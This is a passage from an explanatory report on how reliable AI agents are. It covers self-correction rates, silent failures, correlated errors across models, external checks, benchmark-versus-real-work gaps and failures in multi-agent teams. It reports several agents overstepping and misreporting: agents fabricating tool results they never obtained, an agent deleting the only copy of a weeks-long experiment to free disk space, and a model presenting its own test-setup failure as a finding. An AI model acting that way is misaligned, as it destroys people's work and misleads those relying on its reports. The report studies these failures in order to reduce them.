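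The repair rate r is the chance of noticing an error times the chance of fixing it once noticed. An agent that notices 60% of its errors and fixes 90% of those has an r of 54%, which lowers the harmful rate only from 1% to 0.46%. Fixing every error it noticed would lower the rate only to 0.4%, because the agent would still miss 40% of its errors.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If checking spoils a fraction s of the correct steps, it adds (1 − e) × s to the harmful rate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both effects on hard questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better of two correction methods fixed 47.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones. At those rates, an agent that is wrong 30% of the time would be wrong 19% of the time after checking. But an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would be wrong about 5% of the time, because it has far more right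 answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

That model is old, and a checker may leave easy steps alone. But newer agents have a related weakness. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents running on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them it is faulty.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and each checker misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1% of errors, or one per 10,000 steps. If both miss the same errors, they still miss 10%, or one per 1,000 steps, and the second checker catches nothing extra. Adding more checkers doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect, so if those make up 5% of errors, ten checkers will still miss that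 5%.

### Loud and quiet failures

The importer's bank rejected the short account number with an error message, but nothing flagged the Danish exchange rate. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much this difference matters. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, while Kraishan's software made one tool call go wrong. The tool returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. A separate model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

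Agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors but to only 58.8% of the wrong values. Even 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs in which Kraishan had changed nothing, though some of those reports concerned real errors in the test environment. Models that reason at length noticed fewer faults than ordinary versions from the same family. Telling agents to check each result made no measurable difference.

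Agents that missed a wrong value sometimes still completed the task. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced the share of runs that ended in the right state. But such effects were hard to measure, because two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

When a tool fails, agents sometimes make up the result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from a tool failure in 19 to 68% of runs, but in 6 to 26% they confidently reported a result they had never obtained. The problem began when the agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it received it, before retrying anything.

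*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. Annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After making a mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. The annotators marked only decisions that led away from any solution, not minor slips, so agents probably recover more often from errors in general.

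Recovery depended as much on the agent's environment as on the agent. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got little feedback and stayed stuck. Developers can therefore raise r without changing the model by giving it tools that report problems clearly.

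The scoring also missed some damage. The test counted one run as solved even though the agent, when it ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

Agents also recover poorly once a desktop task has gone wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents by having them take over their own failed runs without any hint of what had happened. GPT-5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test with 2,250 faulty desktop states, in which the best result for recognising that something was wrong was 44%. Both tests leave out mistakes that agents correct at once, so they describe the hard cases.

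### Whose mistake it is

Models are worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently already had the knowledge to fix these errors.

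Models show a similar bias when asked to verify answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when their own answer was wrong. A checking agent built on the same model as the worker may therefore be most lenient when the worker is wrong.

Separate judges also struggle with long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in complete runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks, and accuracy fell further as runs got longer.

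Newer models are better at recognising when they lack an answer. The commercial testing firm Signal65 asked models questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test didn't cover plausible wrong numbers, which are harder to spot than a gap in a document.

### Twenty edits in a row

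*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tests how well models preserve a document's content when nobody checks it between edits. The researchers took real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and asked models to make a complicated change and then, in a new session, reverse it. In the accounting example, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is an error.

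The researchers chained ten pairs of edits, each consisting of a change and its reversal. After each pair, a program written for that type of document compared the contents with the original. It ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g. A score of 100 means nothing of substance has changed. A critical failure is a loss of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
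|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss for all 19 models was 50%. Scores on short tests were poor predictors of scores on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Losses slowed along the chain. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at its initial rate, its final score would have been about 56 instead of 71.5.

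Rare, critical failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many other edits were nearly perfect. A simple check would catch only some of this damage. A program that counts ledger entries would detect deletions, which caused most of the loss in weaker models. But the best models mostly kept the entries and got their contents wrong, which a count would miss.

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Giving four models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their final scores by six points on average. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

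Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later clarified that the study was a stress test. It measured whether content survived, not whether users got what they wanted, and its simple tools didn't represent commercial products. The notes add that such products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised software, but don't say by how much. In terms of the repair formula, the study measured chains in which r is close to zero.

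Progress has been fast. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart, and developers have since replaced both. But newer models still lose some content. *AVCodeEdit* (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models edit audio and video projects in three rounds. By the third round, material that should have stayed unchanged passed 88 to 92% of the checks it had originally passed.

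### Silent failures in one working system

Laboratory tests can't show how long an error stays hidden in daily use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) investigated 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner summaries and alerts. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. People reading the output found roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a summary looked shallow or had never arrived.

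In four of the incidents, the system turned an error into plausible text. In one, a malformed character in a note caused a request to a language model to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages in place of the day's findings. Another model, instructed to look for themes in those findings, wrote a confident analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine report. In another of the four, an ordinary script produced the false report without using a model.

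The remaining 18 were more familiar software problems. In the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked a backup and also the tools meant to diagnose the fault, and the software recorded the tools' empty results as normal. In another incident, the program that ran the checks looked in the wrong field of a file for the code of 67 checks. It found nothing to run, so those checks passed for months without testing anything.

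Wu's figures come from one system, which Wu built and operates, and the 70% is approximate. The study excluded failures that the tests caught in time, so it can't show how many they prevented. The tests were poor at anticipating new problems. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could have fully prevented none of them, while checks added afterwards would block 13 from recurring.

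Wu then tried to automate the human reader. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that looks for signs of fabrication in the system's output and passes suspicious cases to a language model. It caught all six examples of known problems but none of four new ones. Sixteen of 24 incidents left no text for it to read. The program itself also failed silently ten times during development.

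### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models may get the same questions wrong, which makes one a poor backup for the other. They may also give the same wrong answer, which is worse for voting because different wrong answers would split the vote.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and had questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different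 companies.

Faulty test questions explain some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such questions are too rare to account for the high averages that Kim and colleagues found.

Shared errors also distort checking. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Better models were underrated because they lost marks where they were right and the grader was wrong.

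*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured how often models made errors on the same questions when deciding how bets on real events had turned out. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If two checkers each missed 10% of errors and overlapped that much, both would miss 7.7% of errors, instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently. The usual cause was ambiguous or misleading evidence that all the models had read. Using different models doesn't remove that kind of error. For example, the "kr" on the Gothenburg invoice is equally ambiguous to every model that sees only that page.

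A vote among more models can even be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models an equal vote probably lowered the vote's accuracy.

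Discussion among agents can remove whatever independence they had. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents that agreed on a wrong answer early tended to keep it and ignore later corrections. When a minority of agents had the right answer, they gave in to the majority more often than they persuaded it.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model avoids simple slips, so its remaining errors are harder to see. This is a hypothesis drawn from a few older models, but it fits the finding that accurate models share more errors. If it holds, r may fall along with e as models improve.

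### Remedies and their measured effects

The case for typed interfaces, which require each value to have a fixed format, rests more on reasoning than on measured effects. They stop a hand-off with an empty or malformed field, such as a flight booking without a departure airport. But nearly all the wrong values in Kraishan's experiment had the right format, so a typed interface would have accepted them. *RevGuard* (2026) adds a rule that software rejects any document edit written for an outdated version. A follow-up study of 96 runs tested a repair to RevGuard's verifier but was too small to rule out harm elsewhere.

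The evidence for checkpoints is stronger. In *MT-Web2Code* (2026), 13 coding agents changed web pages over several rounds. Their quality held up when each round started from a correct page, but dropped substantially when they continued from their own earlier work. However, the researchers supplied the correct pages, whereas a working system has to judge which version is sound. The slide editor in *ACE* (2026) made 3 of 18 tasks worse while trying to correct itself. It now returns to an earlier version if its own critic scored that version higher. This works only when the critic detects the decline, and no rollback can undo an action such as a payment.

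The evidence on using diverse models is mixed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade each step, but only to the extent that the models' errors differ. Voting can't detect an error when all the models agree on the same wrong answer. Even repeating a review with the same model can help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by one model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so each usually found something the other had missed. That figure doesn't measure what both reviews missed.

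Training a model specifically to check work has clearer benefits. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in long runs, and it outperformed much larger models. When Scout picked the best of several attempts, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer tasks, from 75.6% to 78% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. This method needs several complete attempts, so it suits work that a company can discard, such as a draft program.

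The largest measured effect comes from checks outside the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, a program that tests every tool result and rechecks any that fail. The software around the model then decides whether to trust the result. When a quarter of the results were faulty, 3.3% of the agents' answers were wrong with SilentGuard, compared with 24.6% without protection. Warning the agent helped much less, unless the prompt also allowed it to answer "cannot be determined". Allowing that answer cut the share of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

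An outside check can catch only the errors that its information reveals. A rule that rejects unusual exchange rates wouldn't have stopped the Gothenburg payment, because 7.5 was the correct rate for Danish kroner. Comparing the invoice with the importer's own purchase order would have exposed the mistake if the order gave the currency as Swedish kronor. SilentGuard achieved its low error rate by declining to answer, not by repairing faulty results, and its agents answered only 67% of the tasks. At the importer, the accountant would have to handle the other third.

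## Do results from tidy tasks hold in complex environments?

The Towers of Hanoi is about as tidy as a task can be. Every agent in MAKER saw all the disks, no disk moved between turns, and each position had one correct move. Offices and live computer networks are rarely this tidy, and agents do much worse there than on tidy test tasks. Estimates of the gap vary widely, and it isn't clear whether the gap is closing.

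### What makes real environments harder

An agent usually sees only some of the facts that could affect the right next step. Voting among copies of an agent assumes that each copy has the information the step requires. If a supplier phones the Dublin accountant to cancel an invoice, no copy of the payment agent has a record of the call, so every copy votes to pay.

The environment can also change while the agent works. Under the product rule, a step counts as finished once the agent has done it correctly, but correct work can go out of date. For example, an agent may copy a supplier's bank details accurately on Monday, but if the supplier closes the account before Friday, a payment sent that day will go to a closed account.

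The product rule's assumption that nobody repairs errors is realistic for actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent that emails a confidential price list to a competitor can't get the list back.

Feedback on whether a step was right may come late or never. Using the product rule or deciding how many votes a step needs requires knowing the per-step success rate, and measuring that rate means finding out which steps were right. If an agent puts an expense in the wrong tax category, the importer may first learn of it from an auditor two years later, after the agent has repeated the mistake hundreds of times.

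Both formulas also assume that each step has a correct answer, but there may not be one when the goal is underspecified. If an agent is told to pay the urgent invoices first, one copy might choose those closest to their due date, while another might choose those from the supplier who complains most. A vote among the copies would show only which interpretation is more common.

Agents often handle such gaps badly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, cites a test in which models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. It also cites a study with simulated tools for banking, health records and smart homes. Even the safest agent in that study failed in a potentially severe way in 23.9% of test cases, often because it acted on an assumption that its instructions didn't support.

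The right way to split the work into steps may also be unknown. Applying the product rule requires knowing the number of steps, and MAKER needed the steps themselves to be specified in advance. An agent asked why the accounts don't balance can't list its steps until it has some idea whether it is looking for a typing error or a theft.

### Why tests can't cover every combination

Testers can't try every situation beforehand because there are far too many. Suppose the importer's system depends on 30 independent conditions, each with two possible values. For example, the supplier is new or known, the exchange-rate service is up or down, and the accountant is at work or away. These conditions can combine in 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, ways. At one test per second, trying them all would take 34 years, and one more condition would double that. A suite of 10,000 tests would cover about one combination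 in 100,000.

Most of these combinations probably behave alike, so testers can skip many of them. Eight well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values, which is enough if no failure depends on more than two conditions. Failures that need many conditions at once are harder to find. A failure that requires ten particular values appears in only one random test in 1,024, and one that requires 20 appears in about one in a million. These combinations also describe conditions at a single moment. If conditions can change during a task, the order of the changes may matter too, and there are far more possible histories than combinations.

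### When skill at the parts doesn't add up

Testing each skill separately may not get around this problem, because agents that are good at every part of a task are often not good at the whole, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. Their starkest example is TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which agents plan multi-day trips that must meet many conditions, such as a budget. OpenAI's GPT-4 met all the conditions in 0.6% of its plans, although it met each individual condition far more often.

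A result like this could occur even if combining skills adds no difficulty of its own. If agents met each of ten independent conditions 60% of the time, about 0.6% of their plans would meet all ten. But the conditions on a trip are not independent, since a cheaper hotel may mean a longer journey. The error analysis for TravelPlanner also found mistakes that arise only in the whole task. Agents lost sight of the overall plan while working on one part, failed to look up information at the right point, and lost track of which conditions they had met as the number of conditions grew.

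A later reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, raised the score to about 10%. Combining reasoning models with programs that formally check a plan raised it to about 65% in the best reported set-up. Reliable feedback from outside the model therefore removed much of the shortfall, at least for conditions that a program can check.

Agents show a similar weakness with tools. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models are good at choosing a single tool but do much worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. They also cite a study in which web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks but under 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The agents still had the information, but they lost track of the objective or kept repeating the same actions.

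In a study of ten leading agents, using more computation for longer reasoning or extra attempts didn't reliably improve performance. The agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had solved the task. MAKER avoided that problem because its agents' correct answers matched one another exactly.

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Albayaydh and colleagues also chose papers that analyse failures, so we can't tell from their collection how often agents fail overall. They do report large gains, for example on WebArena, a test of web browsing, where the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months. People succeed about 78% of the time. They found progress most convincing on short, narrow and well-specified tasks.

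### Messy tasks and human judges

METR designed its original time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. This makes the comparison between agents and people fair, but it leaves out the earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that most jobs depend on. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its collection. In follow-up work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon on one kind of work could have a horizon of minutes on another.

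The choice of scoring matters because software can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, asks agents to fix reported problems in open-source software. According to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke project conventions. Leaked solutions and weak tests can also inflate scores. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a re-analysis in which correcting for both lowered one early agent's SWE-bench score from about 12.5% to 4%.

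In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks without clear, fast feedback to METR's measurements. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Faisal describes the same results more favourably, reporting that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The best models therefore seem to be near the threshold for this task. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how quickly models are improving at them.

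The way developers train models is a likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easiest to apply when a program can check success immediately. The research group Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the group warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

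### Tests on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

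A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is done, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if every later step had been perfect.

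Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) followed in November, testing six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. The test covers a handful of tasks at one organisation, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

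*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how OpenAI's agents perform on research tasks set by its own employees. The agents finish 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Success depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at about 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

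These figures are much lower than METR's results would suggest. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks if its hazard rate is constant, and about 86% if the rate falls over time following a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.6. The comparison is rough, because METR and OpenAI may have tested different models and OpenAI's employees choose which tasks to delegate.

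The writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap between benchmark performance and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted benchmark scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success. The results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The ratios depend on the conversion, and critics questioned whether the benchmark index was suitable for it. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible.

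Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based estimates did. But employees may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

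### Useful work despite the gap

Plenty of valuable work is tidy enough for current agents. The models that fall short of Epoch's standard are from the same generation as those that finish many software tasks of a day or more in METR's tests. In its September post, OpenAI reported that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judged the results. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

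Real tasks can also succeed despite many small errors that the product rule would count as failures. If nine in ten of an agent's mistakes are as harmless as an awkward phrase in an email, the chain can be about ten times as long for the same risk of a serious mistake. Repairing nine in ten mistakes would allow the same increase in length.

Companies can make the environment tidier, too. They can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where its mistakes don't affect the real one, or use a dry run, in which the software lists what it would do without doing it. The importer could start each payment run with a dry run and then hold the payments for a day, so that the accountant can cancel any that look wrong. Keeping exchange rates fixed while a batch is running would stop one part of the state from changing. Rejecting invoices without a three-letter currency code would have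 prevented the misreading of "kr".

These measures have drawbacks. Holding payments can make them late, and a copy of the importer's ledger doesn't show how its suppliers would react. Simulations can also mislead evaluators. In the study of banking, health and smart-home tools, a language model imitated the tools and an automatic judge looked for failures. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures the study identified. A sandbox is still a tidy environment, so even after a good result, a company should expect some new failures when it connects the agent to live systems.

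### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Evaluators could give the same models two versions of each task that take a person equally long. In the tidy version, the agent would get full instructions, a fixed environment and quick feedback. In the messy version, it would get only what an employee gets. Experts would judge both versions by the same standard, without knowing which work came from a model. If they judged the messy version more strictly, its environment could look harder than it is.

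A falling ratio between the two time horizons would then show that real work is catching up. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap stays 33-fold, and messy work remains about 18 months behind tidy work. The difference in hours would be a misleading measure because it keeps growing even when the ratio stays the same.

The set of tasks would have to stay the same from one round to the next. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, its average score could stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

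Evaluators could also add one difficulty at a time to see which causes the most errors. The importer could run last year's invoices through a copy of its system, first with complete records and then with some records hidden from the agents. If the hidden records caused most of the extra errors, giving the agents better access to records might help more than buying a better model.

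## Does dividing work among agents reduce errors or add them?

MAKER, the extreme case of decomposition, used a separate agent for every move of a puzzle and made more than a million moves without an error. Results for ordinary teams of agents are mixed. In one large comparison, dividing the work raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial questions but lowered it from 57% to 17% on a planning game.

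Both results have a plausible explanation. A smaller job gives an agent less to read and remember, and its result can be checked before other agents use it. But each hand-off can lose or distort information, as when the traveller's departure airport was never passed to the booking agent.

### How the two effects trade off

Suppose a single agent does ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, so 60% of its runs contain no error. Ten agents with one step each might get 98% of steps right because they have less to keep track of. They would succeed 82% of the time if nothing went wrong between them, but they need nine hand-offs. If each hand-off spoils the work 1% of the time, their success rate falls to 75%. If each spoils it 5% of the time, the rate falls to 51%, worse than the single agent. The two designs break even when about 3.4% of hand-offs go wrong.

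A coarser split can beat both. Two agents with five steps each need only one hand-off. If they got 97% of steps right and the hand-off failed 5% of the time, they would succeed 70% of the time. These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out checks at the hand-offs, which could remove errors, but it shows why the best number of agents can differ from task to task.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

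*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. Human experts developed the categories by reading a smaller set of logs, and a language model then used those categories to label more than 1,600 logs.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
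| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one example, an agent that operated a phone app had the app's username requirements but didn't pass them to the supervising agent, which didn't request them. The login failed repeatedly, and the task eventually failed. In another, a checking agent confirmed that a chess program compiled but never tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

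Some of these failures were fairly easy to reduce. ChatDev is a team of agents that play the roles in a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the work against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. ChatDev still failed at most of the tasks, and Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't solve the problem.

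The study didn't test a single agent on the same tasks, so its list of team failures can't show that teamwork causes them. A single agent can also repeat steps, disobey instructions or stop too early. Even in the group named after misalignment between agents, the most common failure is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its actions. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3% of failures. The agents in the seven systems also shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise only when agents have different owners or private information.

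Many of these failures also occur when an agent works alone. In a follow-up study, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the list to 310 runs of an agent built with OpenAI's Codex that investigated faults in computer systems. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 types of failure with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, 4.7 with Kimi K2, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest. Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher numbers as cascades in which an early mistake leads to others. That is plausible, but a count of failure types doesn't show that one caused another.

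Wrong verification was the best predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50%, respectively, with GPT-OSS-120B. Repetition was mostly harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs included repeated steps, and an agent investigating a fault often has good reason to look at the same measurement twice.

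### One agent against four kinds of team

To find out what teamwork itself changes, researchers need to give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
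- A coordinator hands out sub-tasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Debating agents exchange messages over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

All the designs used the same tools, prompts and total token budget. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Tasks | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Independent agents |
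|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The financial questions were easy to divide into separate parts. One agent could study the news about a merger, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

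In the planning game, each move depends on earlier moves. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was necessary. The team then spent much of its budget on messages. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, and the best, the hybrid, succeeded 35% of the time.

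Across all six sets of tasks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The last column below shows what Kim and colleagues call error amplification, which comes from an analysis of the logs.

| Arrangement | Average success | Failed tasks relative to a single agent | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 1.0 | 7.8 |
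| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures create. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half of its tasks. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Error amplification also didn't help to predict success once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account.

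Their independent teams aren't a test of voting either, because nothing compared the agents' answers before a program joined them.

In the logs, coordination seems to remove some errors and add others. The rate of errors from forgotten context was 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents. But new errors appeared, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. Their rate was 1.8% with a coordinator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication. The interaction view of accidents would predict this pattern.

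Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule makes sense, because a good agent leaves a team less to improve. However, the effect behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The rule also has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Debate raised success on office tasks from 63% to 66%, and adding a coordinator worsened results on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. How much the steps of a task depend on each other seems to be a better guide, but the evidence for that is also limited, because it comes mainly from comparing two sets of tasks.

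### How finely to divide a tax decision

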